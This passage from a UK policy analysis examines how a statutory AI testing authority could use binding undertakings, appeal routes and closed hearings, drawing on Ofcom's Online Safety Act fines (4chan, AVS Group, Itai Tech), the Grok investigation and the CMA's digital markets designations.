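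Critics also dislike private negotiations. The CMA received 53 responses on the Apple and Google proposals, and most respondents opposed the use of commitments. The companies made some improvements, such as publishing more figures on how quickly they review apps, and the CMA went ahead. Consultation can improve a deal without letting outsiders block it. An AI authority would have to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish everything else and let a select committee read the questions in confidence.

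Companies that refuse to sign undertakings could gain an advantage by launching while those that signed wait for tests. The authority could prevent this only if it had the power to impose terms at least as strict on any company that refused. Signing would still be worthwhile, because a developer that signed could influence the details of its terms.

Even then, the CMA is unlikely to accept a commitment if compliance is hard to monitor, if the company could easily get around it, or if the company's record gives little confidence that it will comply. A promise to keep risks tolerable is hard to monitor and easy to get around, unlike a promise to give access on a certain day.

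### An undertaking for the example developer

The developer might sign something like this:

> We will give the testing authority 14 days of working access to each new frontier model before we supply it to any customer in any country. We will provide the version we intend to supply, with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible. If access starts late or stops working, we will postpone the model's release by the time lost. The authority will not delay the model further unless it finds signs of serious danger. If a binding foreign law stops us from giving access, we will show the authority that law and keep the model off sale in the UK until the tests are finished. Neither a foreign government's request nor a rival's refusal to sign excuses us. We may ask to be released from this promise if we stop developing frontier models, if Parliament passes a general rule on the same subject, or if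 these tests no longer measure the dangers that concern the authority. The authority will publish our request, take comments for ten working days and decide within 30 days. We will keep our promise in the meantime. If we are released and the reason no longer applies, the promise will bind us again. The promise covers every company in our group and expires after 18 months.

The words "any country" would be less provocative in an undertaking than in a British order, because the company would be accepting them voluntarily. The sentence about foreign requests would be the hardest to negotiate. A developer bound by it in September 2026 would have had to refuse the White House or break its promise. The authority could concede this point if the developer agreed to keep the model off the British market until the tests were finished.

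### The statute it would need

AISI couldn't enforce such an undertaking today. Parliament would have to name a testing authority and let it accept undertakings without first opening an investigation, since there is nothing to investigate when a developer has broken no rule. The statute should also make undertakings binding on foreign parent companies. Google's cookie commitments, for example, covered its American parent, Alphabet, and the rest of the group.

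The consultation rules would need an exception for urgent cases. If the example developer offered its undertaking on a Monday, 21 days before launch, an 11-working-day consultation would end on day 15. Two weeks of tests starting the next day would finish on day 29, after the launch. The authority should be able to accept the undertaking immediately for one release and consult on its longer-term provisions during the tests.

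Parliament could copy the Competition Act's fines and its rule on false information, but it should let the court act earlier. Under that Act, the CMA can ask for an order only once a company has failed to keep its commitment. For the open-weight variant, that could mean waiting until the weights were public. A testing law should let a judge act on evidence that the developer is about to break its commitment, such as a scheduled upload.

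## Appeals and judicial review

Courts would also hear developers' challenges to the testing authority's decisions. If a developer thinks officials misread a test and held back its model without good reason, its chances of success would depend largely on whether the law allows a merits appeal or applies only the judicial review standard. In a merits appeal, the tribunal decides whether the decision was right and may replace it with its own. Under the judicial review standard, it considers only whether the decision was lawful, rational and fairly made.

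### One delay under two standards

Suppose Parliament has adopted a 28-day standstill, and on day 28 the authority extends it by 14 days because of a hacking test. With its safeguards off, the hosted model broke into a test network in 6 of 40 attempts. The developer's expert finds from the transcripts that in five of those six the model used a password the testers had left in an open file, and concludes that the score mostly reflects a badly built test. The authority's scientists reply that real hospitals also leave passwords exposed.

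On judicial review, the judge would check that the statute allowed the extension, that officials had let the developer respond to the results, and that they had considered the point about the password. The judge would then ask whether a reasonable authority could have reached the same conclusion. If the scientists had a sensible answer on the password, the developer would lose, even if the judge found its expert more convincing. If they had ignored the point, the judge would probably quash the extension, but the authority could then consider the point properly and make the same decision.

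In a merits appeal, both experts would give evidence and the tribunal would decide which to believe. It might tell the testers to remove the password and repeat the 40 attempts. If the model then got in only once, the tribunal could cancel the extension.

The dispute over Chevron's helideck stairs shows how much it can matter whether a tribunal considers evidence obtained after an inspector issues a notice. The tribunal cancelled the notice only because of Chevron's later strength tests. If it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known, it would have upheld a modified version. A Scottish appeal judge described this narrower approach as essentially a form of judicial review, although it wasn't quite that. In the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), Lady Black wrote that cancelling a notice because of later evidence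 implies no criticism of an inspector who had to act quickly.

Two rules in that regime would cause problems for AI. First, the tribunal had to judge the stairs as they were on the day of the notice. Under the same rule, the developer could show that the password had distorted the score, but not that the model had since been fixed. Second, an inspector can't withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, even if there is strong new evidence, so the company has to appeal. A testing law should let the authority lift its own order as soon as the developer shows that a fix works.

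### The existing routes

| Decision | Who hears the challenge | Standard | Does a challenge suspend the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's final decisions and fines under the Online Safety Act | Upper Tribunal | Judicial review | Not automatically |
| CMA designations and conduct requirements under the DMCC Act | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Judicial review | Only if the tribunal says so |
| CMA fines under the DMCC Act | Competition Appeal Tribunal | The tribunal can cancel or reduce the fine | Yes |
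| FCA decision notices, such as fines | Upper Tribunal | Merits | Yes |
| FCA requirements that take effect at once | Upper Tribunal | Merits, but the FCA makes any new decision | Only if the tribunal says so |
| Orders blocking a takeover | High Court | Judicial review | Only if the court says so |
| Health and safety prohibition notices | Employment tribunal | Merits | Only if the tribunal says so |

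Under section 168 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the Upper Tribunal can only dismiss an appeal or quash Ofcom's decision and send it back, so it can't set a smaller fine itself. The Act pauses some duties when a company contests its place on Ofcom's register of the most important services, but it doesn't similarly pause final decisions and fines. A company can't use this route to challenge an information notice. According to Pinsent Masons, decisions outside a short list of appealable ones can only go to judicial review in the Administrative Court, part of the High Court.

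Section 103 of the DMCC Act, in *Part 1 Digital Markets*, limits the Competition Appeal Tribunal to judicial review principles for most decisions, but not for fines. A fined company has 28 days to apply to the tribunal under *Appeals in relation to penalties*, a section of the Enterprise Act 2002 that also applies to DMCC fines, and doesn't have to pay until the tribunal has decided. In ordinary competition cases, such as a finding that a company abused its dominance, the same tribunal hears appeals on the merits (Henderson Chambers, *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK*, 2025).

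Financial firms get the fullest review. Osborne Clarke describes a case in the Upper Tribunal as a complete rehearing, not an appeal. A rehearing can be risky for the person who requests it. When one manager contested a ban and a public censure, the FCA asked the tribunal to add a fine. Under *Part IX Hearings and Appeals* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the tribunal can consider evidence that the FCA never saw. It decides what the FCA should do in disciplinary cases, but in most others, including those about a requirement on one firm, it can only dismiss the case or send it back with findings that the FCA must follow.

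Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a company has 28 days to file a claim contesting a takeover order, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which tells an employer to remedy a breach, but does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice.

In most of these regimes, an appeal suspends payment of a fine but leaves urgent protective orders in force. A testing law should follow that pattern, because a developer can pay a fine a year late but can't recall model weights once they are published.

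### How long cases take

Both kinds of challenge are slow. In *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), a Chinese-backed investor went to the High Court to contest an order to sell a chip designer. LetterOne, an investment group with Russian founders, contested an order to sell its broadband company, Upp, and took the case to the Court of Appeal in *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). In *Nvayo Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), an electronic money firm asked the Upper Tribunal to suspend restrictions on its business.

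The FCA fined and banned two pension advisers, Richard Fenech and Heather Dunne, in decision notices dated January 2024 (CMS, *FCA/Upper Tribunal*). They asked for a rehearing, and the Upper Tribunal gave its first judgment on 27 April 2026 (*Fenech and Dunne v FCA*). TikTok is still contesting a data protection fine from April 2023, and lost an appeal on a preliminary issue in summer 2026 (Monckton Chambers, *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok*, 2026).

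| Case | What the judges decided | Time since the contested decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nvayo | Whether to suspend the latest restrictions | 76 days |
| FTDI | A judicial review, with an expedited hearing | 262 days |
| LetterOne | A judicial review, at first instance | 23 months |
| Fenech and Dunne | A rehearing, with the penalties left for later | About 27 months |
| TikTok | A preliminary issue only | About 40 months |

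FTDI's owner filed its claim on the last of the 28 days allowed and asked the court to suspend the order until the claim was decided. The court heard that request 44 days later and refused it. If the example developer filed on day 29 and also waited 44 days, the hearing would take place a month after the 14-day extension ended. FTDI's case took 262 days, in which Google would release about 21 models if it kept up this autumn's pace. A developer that won after that long might have no further use for the model.

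A developer that won a judicial review would probably get no damages, because English courts don't award them merely because a public body acted unlawfully. LetterOne had to sell Upp 14 months before the High Court ruled on its claim, so winning would not have returned the company to it.

Suspending the standstill during an appeal would instead put the public at risk. The developer could file a weak case on day 29 and release the model that afternoon. If it released the open-weight variant, the authority might win the case nine months later but would be unable to recall the weights.

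A right of appeal can also come too late for outsiders who think the authority has been too lenient. Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask to appeal against Ofcom's main decisions, and the DMCC Act lets such people contest a CMA decision not to act. A group of hospitals might likewise want to contest the authority's decision to clear a model that could attack them. The Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal)* (2026) gives outsiders three months to seek permission to appeal in online safety cases, although Ofcom had suggested one. Campaigners need time to find lawyers and money, but an appeal cannot recall weights that are already public. The authority could publish its decision to clear an open-weight model a week before release, so that objectors could go to a judge first.

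### Evidence the developer can't see

Some of the evidence for delaying a model may be secret, and how the court should protect it depends on what it contains. If it contains the developer's trade secrets, the judge can keep the public out while the company sees everything. If it contains the authority's test questions, the company's outside lawyers and an independent expert could read them after promising not to pass them on. If it is an intelligence report about a gang that plans to use the model, the government may want to withhold it from the company entirely.

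That requires a closed material procedure, in which the court can base its decision on evidence that one side never sees. The High Court's *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026) explains how courts try to reduce the unfairness. The government's law officers appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer whom the excluded party usually chooses. The advocate reads the secret evidence, argues that as much of it as possible should be released, and challenges the rest in the party's interests but without taking its instructions. Since 2013 the High Court and the courts above it have been able to use this procedure in any civil case. If Parliament sent AI appeals to a tribunal, it would need to provide for closed hearings there.

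The developer's engineers are the people most likely to notice a flaw in a test, but they would be excluded from the closed hearing. A special advocate might read the description of the test network without realising that a stored password mattered. The advocate should therefore have a security-cleared technical expert, and the authority should give the company a summary of the secret material (a "gist"). The authority could disclose in the gist that the model succeeded six times and relied on a stored password in five of them, without describing the network. The High Court recorded in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) that special advocates and an inquiry had agreed to summarise some closed material so that the claimant could use it.

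Special advocates also need protection from the government. In January 2026, staff from the Government Legal Department took sensitive papers from a special advocate's safe, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*. Some of the papers were legally privileged, and she had used the material successfully against the government in closed hearings. In AI cases, the tribunal could store special advocates' papers.

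### Property, fair hearings and expression

Human rights arguments can make judicial review more searching. When an order interferes with a right, the court must decide for itself whether the interference is proportionate. But it must also give "special weight" to decision-makers with particular expertise, for example in national security, as the Court of Appeal explained in LetterOne's case. The example developer could therefore get a judge to examine the length of the delay, though probably not to choose between the two experts' readings of the password.

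The right to property protects companies as well as people. The courts distinguish between taking property, which normally requires compensation, and controlling its use, which doesn't, even if the owner loses a lot of money. A 14-day delay would almost certainly be a control on use. An order to destroy every copy of a model's weights looks much more like taking property, but even then the developer might not recover the full value. LetterOne said it had invested £143.7 million in Upp and had to sell it for far less than it was worth. Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed LetterOne's claim for more compensation.

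The right to a fair hearing matters most for fines. In the 2011 Menarini case, the European Court of Human Rights treated a competition fine on an Italian drug company as criminal in substance, so a court had to be able to review it fully. A testing law that allowed fines of up to £2 billion would be safer with the DMCC Act's rule on fines than with Ofcom's.

The developer could also make the newer argument that a delay restricts freedom of expression, either because publishing weights is a form of expression or because its customers have a right to receive a model's answers. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the court that heard Wikimedia's challenge to rules under the Online Safety Act said that a decision that significantly impaired Wikimedia's operations would probably breach the right to freedom of expression unless the government could justify it. The government can restrict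 expression to protect national security or prevent crime if the restriction is proportionate, and a short delay for testing should usually pass that test. The developer's argument is stronger for the open-weight variant, because releasing it is an act of publication, but the government's case for a delay is also stronger.

### The dispute over the standard

Companies argue that the more an order can damage them, the more closely a court should examine it. They can point to Chevron, whose stairs were safe, and to the pension advisers. The tribunal found that most of the advisers' advice had been suitable, which substantially reduced the FCA's case, although it upheld findings of negligence and dishonesty (Solicitors Journal's *Fenech and Dunne v FCA*). The FCA's opinion of the advice might well have survived judicial review. The title of Michelmores' *The difficulty or near impossibility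 of challenging final orders* sums up investors' complaint about takeovers.

Governments have nevertheless moved towards judicial review rather than merits appeals. Hogan Lovells' *JR Back in Vogue* noted that ministers had chosen it for takeover screening, subsidies and online safety, and the DMCC Act later applied it to most digital markets decisions. Regulators say that a merits appeal takes longer and costs more. They also worry that technical questions would go to judges who may see one such case a year, and who may favour whichever side can afford more experts. The authority is unlikely to be able to afford more experts than a £20 billion developer.

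The worry about expertise is more convincing than the one about delay. FTDI's judicial review was much faster than the pension case, but its hearing was expedited, and LetterOne's review took almost as long as the rehearing. The health and safety inspector also warned of delay in Chevron's case, but the Supreme Court answered that a notice which stays in force gives the employer a reason to hurry. A developer that couldn't release its model until it won would have the same reason.

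A developer's incentive to appeal also depends on who pays the legal costs. Ofcom wanted the loser of an online safety appeal to pay the winner's costs, but in August the Tribunal Procedure Committee kept the usual rule that each side pays its own unless someone behaves unreasonably. Industry groups had argued that many challengers would be small businesses or charities, and the committee noted that Ofcom can recover its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. Neither reason applies well to frontier AI, because the developers are rich and, if only five or six of them paid such fees, each would be helping to pay for its rivals' failed appeals. A testing law could require large developers to pay the other side's costs when they lose.

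### A judge within days, then a panel

A fast interim hearing would catch the most obvious mistakes. The developer would file its case on day 29, and a judge would hear it by video no later than day 31. The judge could lift the extension at once if officials had tested the wrong version of the model or missed a legal deadline.

An interim hearing is less useful when experts disagree. Nvayo had to show that suspending the restrictions would not put consumers at significant risk, and the harm to its own business didn't count. A developer could hardly prove in an hour that its model was harmless. That test is right for open weights, but for a hosted model the judge could also weigh the developer's losses, since the authority could still restrict the model later.

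Deciding the password dispute requires people who can read the transcripts. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2026) decides each case with a chair and two ordinary members, and an employment tribunal can appoint expert assessors for health and safety appeals. A panel for AI appeals could have a judge and two technical members, drawn from a standing list of people with security clearance and no recent contracts with developers. The technical members could also question secret evidence themselves, so less would depend on the special advocate.

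The panel should decide what the test showed, and the authority should decide how much risk is acceptable. The panel would have the powers of a merits tribunal on the first question and would apply the judicial review standard to the second. Some arguments will involve both questions. For example, how often hospitals leave passwords in open files is a question of fact, but whether one success in 40 attempts justifies a delay is a judgement about risk that ministers and Parliament should be able to influence.

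Forty more attempts without the password might take a day, so the panel could rule by day 38. That would shorten the extension by only four days. But the finding would bind the authority on day 42, when it has to decide whether to prohibit the release, and a prohibition could delay the release by months. If the panel missed its deadline, the hold could lapse for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one.

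## What Ofcom and the CMA have done with their new powers

Ofcom and the CMA have used powers like these long enough to give some idea of how a testing authority might fare. The CMA's digital markets powers took effect in January 2025, and the main duties in the Online Safety Act followed between March and July. Since then Ofcom has mostly pursued small pornography sites, while the CMA has taken on Apple and Google.

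### Ofcom's fines

Ofcom (2025) counted 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps in its first seven months of enforcement. By mid-2026 it had investigated more than 100 services and was overseeing more than 100,000 companies, according to GRC Report. It had fined 11 providers by early October, and *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies* (Ferguson, 2026) reported another round on 30 November. Its fines now total close to £8 million.

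The table covers 13 of these providers. It draws mainly on Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which Ofcom has kept updating. The weeks run from the opening of the investigation to the decision on the main breach, and the fines exclude daily penalties.

| Provider | Weeks | Fines | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | 18 | £1,050,000 | Still had sites without proper age checks at the decision |
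| Itai Tech | 28 | £55,000 | Blocked UK users and paid |
| Kick Online Entertainment | 28 | £830,000 | Introduced age checks |
| 8579 LLC | 29 | £1,400,000 | Most of its sites now name another company as their provider |
| Fapello | 33 | £630,000 | Blocked UK users |
| Youngtek Solutions | 37 | £600,000 | Introduced age checks |
| 4chan | 40 | £540,000 | Sued Ofcom in the United States |
| Xgroovy | 51 | £730,000 | Introduced age checks, then blocked UK users |
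| First Time Videos | 53 | £80,000 | Almost certainly paid |
| Porntrex | 54 | Part of the £875,000 | |
| Web Prime | 64 | £400,000 of the £875,000 | |
| Cyberitic | 64 | Part of the £875,000 | |
| ZD Media | 64 | Part of the £875,000 | |

The median case took 40 weeks, but the true figure is probably higher because this one excludes investigations that are still open. Ofcom has also slowed down. It opened five of these cases on 10 September 2025, and decided one after 37 weeks and the last three after 64 weeks.

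The first eight providers in the table received 18 fixed fines between them. Eight of the 18 (44 per cent) were for failing to answer an information notice, and each provider had failed to answer at least one properly. But these eight fines came to only £315,000 of the £5.8 million total (5 per cent), with a median of £30,000. A company with something to hide might well prefer a fine of that size to answering honestly.

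Total penalties are known for ten providers, and the median is £615,000. That is 3.4 per cent of the £18 million that even the smallest company can be fined. The highest total, for 8579 LLC, is 7.8 per cent of that £18 million.

At least seven of the 13 providers are foreign companies, since their names end in LLC, Inc, S.A. or s.r.o., which are not British company types. Three others have names ending in "Ltd", which Britain and several other countries use, and Ofcom has named the remaining three only by their websites. Griffiths wrote that the "vast majority" of the smaller services Ofcom has concentrated on are based overseas.

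That helps to explain why only two providers had paid by October. Ofcom had collected £135,000, of which £55,000 came from Itai Tech. The other £80,000 almost certainly came from First Time Videos, since it matches the fine reported in *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures* (McGrady, 2026). No provider that owed more than £100,000 had paid.

Ofcom also closed some cases without a fine. It dropped one against Trendio, which had tried in good faith to introduce age checks by the deadline, and one against Duplanto, which had blocked British users soon after the duty began. Ofcom's page on the programme, last updated in May 2026, records no court order to block any of these sites.

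### 4chan

On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan, the American message board, an information notice asking for its assessment of the risk that users would come across illegal content. The Act requires every such service to make this assessment. 4chan didn't reply, and on 10 June Ofcom opened an investigation. Ofcom sent a second notice asking about 4chan's worldwide revenue, and 4chan didn't reply to that either.

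Ofcom issued a provisional notice on 13 August, according to Katten. Two weeks later 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing among other things that its demands violated their constitutional right to free speech. Ofcom has refused to disclose its spending on the case because it believes disclosure could harm someone's commercial interests.

On 13 October, 18 weeks after opening the investigation, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for ignoring the two notices. 4chan said it would fight the fine (Figueiredo, 2025, *4chan fined under UK Online Safety Act for failing to respond*).

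The rest of the investigation took until 19 March 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists three more fines: £450,000 for having no effective age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment, and £20,000 for terms of service that didn't explain how 4chan protected people from illegal content. Ofcom gave 4chan two weeks to fix these failures and set penalties totalling £800 a day if it didn't. Those stopped on 1 June at the latest, so 4chan could owe at most about £54,000 in daily penalties across both decisions.

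Two providers had paid by October, and 4chan was not one of them. It has no obvious reason to pay, because it doesn't depend on Ofcom's permission or goodwill for anything and Ofcom can't easily reach its money.

### AVS Group and Itai Tech

AVS Group runs 18 pornography sites with millions of monthly visitors from Britain. Ofcom opened an investigation into the company on 30 July 2025, five days after such sites became legally required to check users' ages, and sent it an information notice the same day. On 3 December Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for the missing age checks and £50,000 for not answering the notice (Ofcom, 2025).

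AVS then had 72 hours to introduce effective checks on its remaining sites. After that, it owed £1,000 a day until it complied or until 16 March 2026, and another £300 a day, for up to 60 days, until it sent Ofcom a full list of its sites. Together, these daily penalties could add less than £120,000 to the bill. If none of the 18 sites had complied, the £1,000 penalty would have come to about £56 a day per site, which a busy website could probably earn back from advertising. After 16 March, continuing without effective checks would have cost AVS nothing more unless Ofcom took further action.

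Itai Tech, a much smaller company, ran Undress.cc, an AI service that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The company also ignored an information notice in June 2025. Ofcom sent it a provisional notice in September and fined it in November, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the information notice (Ofcom, 2025). Itai Tech blocked British users and paid the fines, and Ofcom closed the case.

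The outcome was good for children in Britain, but Ofcom imposed the penalty for letting them see the images, not for making fake nudes of people without their consent. Ofcom could act because one of the duties it enforces happened to cover the case. Those duties fitted the next AI product it investigated less well.

### Grok on X

Grok, a family of AI models from the American developer xAI, is available in a separate app and on the social network X, where it can answer posts and generate images. In early January 2026, users were getting Grok to undress women and children in photographs and sharing the results on X. On 12 January, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and managed the risk of illegal images and whether it was keeping pornography away from children. X changed Grok within days, as regulators in other countries opened their own investigations.

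Ofcom could investigate X because its users see each other's posts, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok app, even though the same model was available on both. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, works as a search engine or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom therefore had no power to investigate the app for producing an illegal image in a private conversation. On 3 February it confirmed that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert.

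In February and March, Ofcom researchers tested how X and Grok behaved, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom needed no special power for this, because anyone can open an account. A testing authority could do the same with the example developer's model after its release, but an ordinary account gives no access to an unreleased model or to one with its safeguards off.

During the investigation, Ofcom also found that account holders who hadn't proved their age could, in certain conditions, still see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this at once. On 14 October, Ofcom dropped its work on the duties to protect children, without finding for or against the company, so that it could concentrate on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Thirty-nine weeks into the investigation, it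 had not issued even a provisional notice, though it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

X's quick fixes could support either side of the argument about compulsion. An open investigation may be enough to make a prominent company act, but the images had caused international outrage, and X would have been under pressure to change Grok even if Ofcom had done nothing. The defect in X's age checks is better evidence that Ofcom's legal powers made a difference, because it had not drawn the same outside complaints, and Ofcom needed those powers and a good deal of testing to find out how X's systems worked.

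### The CMA's first designations

The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, after 269 days. It began investigating Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on 23 January and designated both on 22 October, after 272 days. The DMCC Act normally allows nine months, so the CMA finished the search case three days early and the mobile cases on the last day. Three designations are too few to show how long the CMA typically takes, but it met each deadline against companies that could afford to contest every step.

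A designation changes nothing for users until the CMA adds a rule. In the search case, the first rule of 2026 was the requirement on publishers' content, which came 72 weeks after the investigation began. The fair ranking requirement takes effect only after 100 weeks. In the mobile case, Apple's and Google's app store commitments took effect sooner, after 62 weeks.

The same Act gave the CMA new consumer powers in April 2025. It can now decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, instead of having to go to court, and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It opened its first eight cases under these powers in November 2025, against the ticket sellers StubHub and viagogo, two driving schools (AA and BSM), Gold's Gym, and the retailers Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical. Most concerned sales tactics such as misleading countdown clocks, or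 fees that appeared late in a purchase. The CMA also wrote to warn 100 other businesses about similar practices.

The consumer cases are closer to a testing regime in that they need no designation. The rule already applies to everyone, so officials only have to show that a company broke it. However, officials can't judge a model's hacking ability from its sales page the way they can spot a misleading price on a website.

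### Too slow or too bold?

Critics who call the regulators weak have plenty of figures to cite. *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* was BetaNews' headline about the first fine, of £20,000, and the unpaid fines since then have strengthened the complaint.

Antoniou (2026) is more positive in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, and thinks Ofcom has moved into sustained enforcement across the industry and is strict about its information notices. This is a fair description of Ofcom's activity, but strictness doesn't help much if a company neither answers a notice nor pays the fine.

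Ofcom defended its speed in February, when people were impatient for a result on Grok, by saying that the law obliges it to gather evidence and let a company respond in full before it decides. It also says that the number of fines doesn't reflect many of the improvements companies make. For example, after Ofcom started looking at several file-sharing services, they introduced software that recognises known images of child abuse or stopped serving Britain.

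The dates give this argument some support. Youngtek's breach ended on 22 September 2025, 12 days after Ofcom opened its investigation and eight months before the fine, though Youngtek may have been planning its age checks anyway.

Griffiths partly blames the statute. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site only while a breach is continuing, so a provider can block British users, avoid the order, and unblock them later. Interim orders are meant for urgent cases, but in practice Ofcom needs about as much evidence for one as for a full order. He suggests requiring less evidence for interim orders and letting one order cover copies of a site that appear later at new addresses.

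The opposite complaint is that Britain is trying to regulate the whole internet. 4chan has no British office, and what it publishes is largely legal in the United States. On this view, Ofcom should have no more authority over 4chan than over an American bookshop that a British tourist visits. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) gives the usual answer, that the Act protects people in Britain and doesn't require a platform to restrict what anyone else sees. A company that dislikes the rules can also block British users, and Ofcom will often then leave it alone.

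A testing authority could give the same answer if it held back the example developer's model only from British customers, but 4chan's complaint would be much stronger against an authority that delayed the model worldwide.

### Pressure for growth

The CMA's critics worry instead that ministers have told it to go easy on large companies. On 21 January 2025, a week after the Google search investigation began, the government removed the CMA's chairman, Marcus Bokkerink, because it thought the CMA was not doing enough for economic growth. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, who had once run Amazon's British business. In May ministers used a strategic steer, a formal statement of their priorities for the CMA, to ask for more attention to growth and investment.

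The CMA responded by promising to be faster, more predictable and more proportionate, and to deal with companies more directly. Its leaders argue that competition helps growth, because new companies can't grow if an established one controls their access to customers.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure from ministers affected the CMA's decisions. The CMA opened the mobile investigations two days after Bokkerink's removal, designated all the companies it was investigating and imposed binding rules on Google, so it didn't give up. But it also settled for unenforceable commitments on app stores. Its reason, to get changes sooner, was respectable, though a regulator nervous about ministers might have made the same choice.

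A testing authority would face this problem more acutely. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and the business secretary has already said he fears losing their models. If ministers could dismiss the authority's head for delaying a popular launch, a developer might find it easier to lobby a minister than to appeal. Parliament could require ministers to publish any instruction they give the authority and allow them to dismiss its head only for stated reasons, such as misconduct.

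### What carries over to frontier developers

Much of Ofcom's trouble comes from pursuing companies that are hard to identify or contact. It sent Xgroovy an information notice in September 2025 and had to resend it to new contact details six months later. In February 2026, nine days before fining 8579 LLC, Ofcom noticed that four sites it associated with that company now named a different provider, Reply Buzzer, in their terms of service. Ofcom had to open a new investigation, and Reply Buzzer ignored its information notice too.

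Frontier developers are few and well known. The example developer would almost certainly answer a notice, because its business customers would ask questions if it ignored a regulator. X answered Ofcom's demands for a large amount of information, and the earlier fines on TikTok and OnlyFans were for wrong answers rather than for failing to reply. A testing authority should expect replies that are late, incomplete or too favourable to the developer, and focus on checking them.

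Griffiths also expects large companies to pay their fines more often. There is little evidence yet under the new Act, because Ofcom's cases against them are unfinished. Digital Watch's *Ofcom steps up child safety enforcement with Telegram and chat site investigations* reported that Ofcom is investigating Telegram as well as X, and in September Ofcom (2026) opened a case against Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. If Aylo loses, its response will be a better guide than 4chan's to how an AI developer would respond. But large companies have the lawyers to prolong a case, and the investigation into X has already taken longer than the one into AVS did.

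The delays would carry over to an AI testing regime unless Parliament wrote a different procedure, since even Ofcom's two quickest fines took 18 weeks. The CMA's record is more encouraging, because it met a statutory deadline all three times. Officials seem to meet deadlines when the law sets them, so a testing authority might also meet a deadline of days if it had enough testers.

When Fapello and Xgroovy blocked British users, Ofcom largely got what it wanted, since children in Britain could no longer open the sites directly. But if a frontier developer did the same, Britain would lose a useful model and still be exposed to its misuse abroad. At least three of the 13 fined providers chose to block Britain, but they are weak evidence for Reynolds's fear because they ran small sites for which an age check could cost more than their British visitors were worth. Google, which has far more to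 lose, has stayed and accepted the CMA's rules.

The Grok case is the most directly relevant to a testing law because the difficulty lay in the wording of the Online Safety Act, not the company's character. Parliament wrote the Act around websites where people post and search, and two years later an AI product fell partly outside it. A testing law that applied to "chatbots" could develop the same gap once developers sold their models mainly as agents or used them only internally. It would be safer to attach the duties to the model and whoever controls it, regardless of the product, so that a change of name in the terms of service doesn't force officials to start again.
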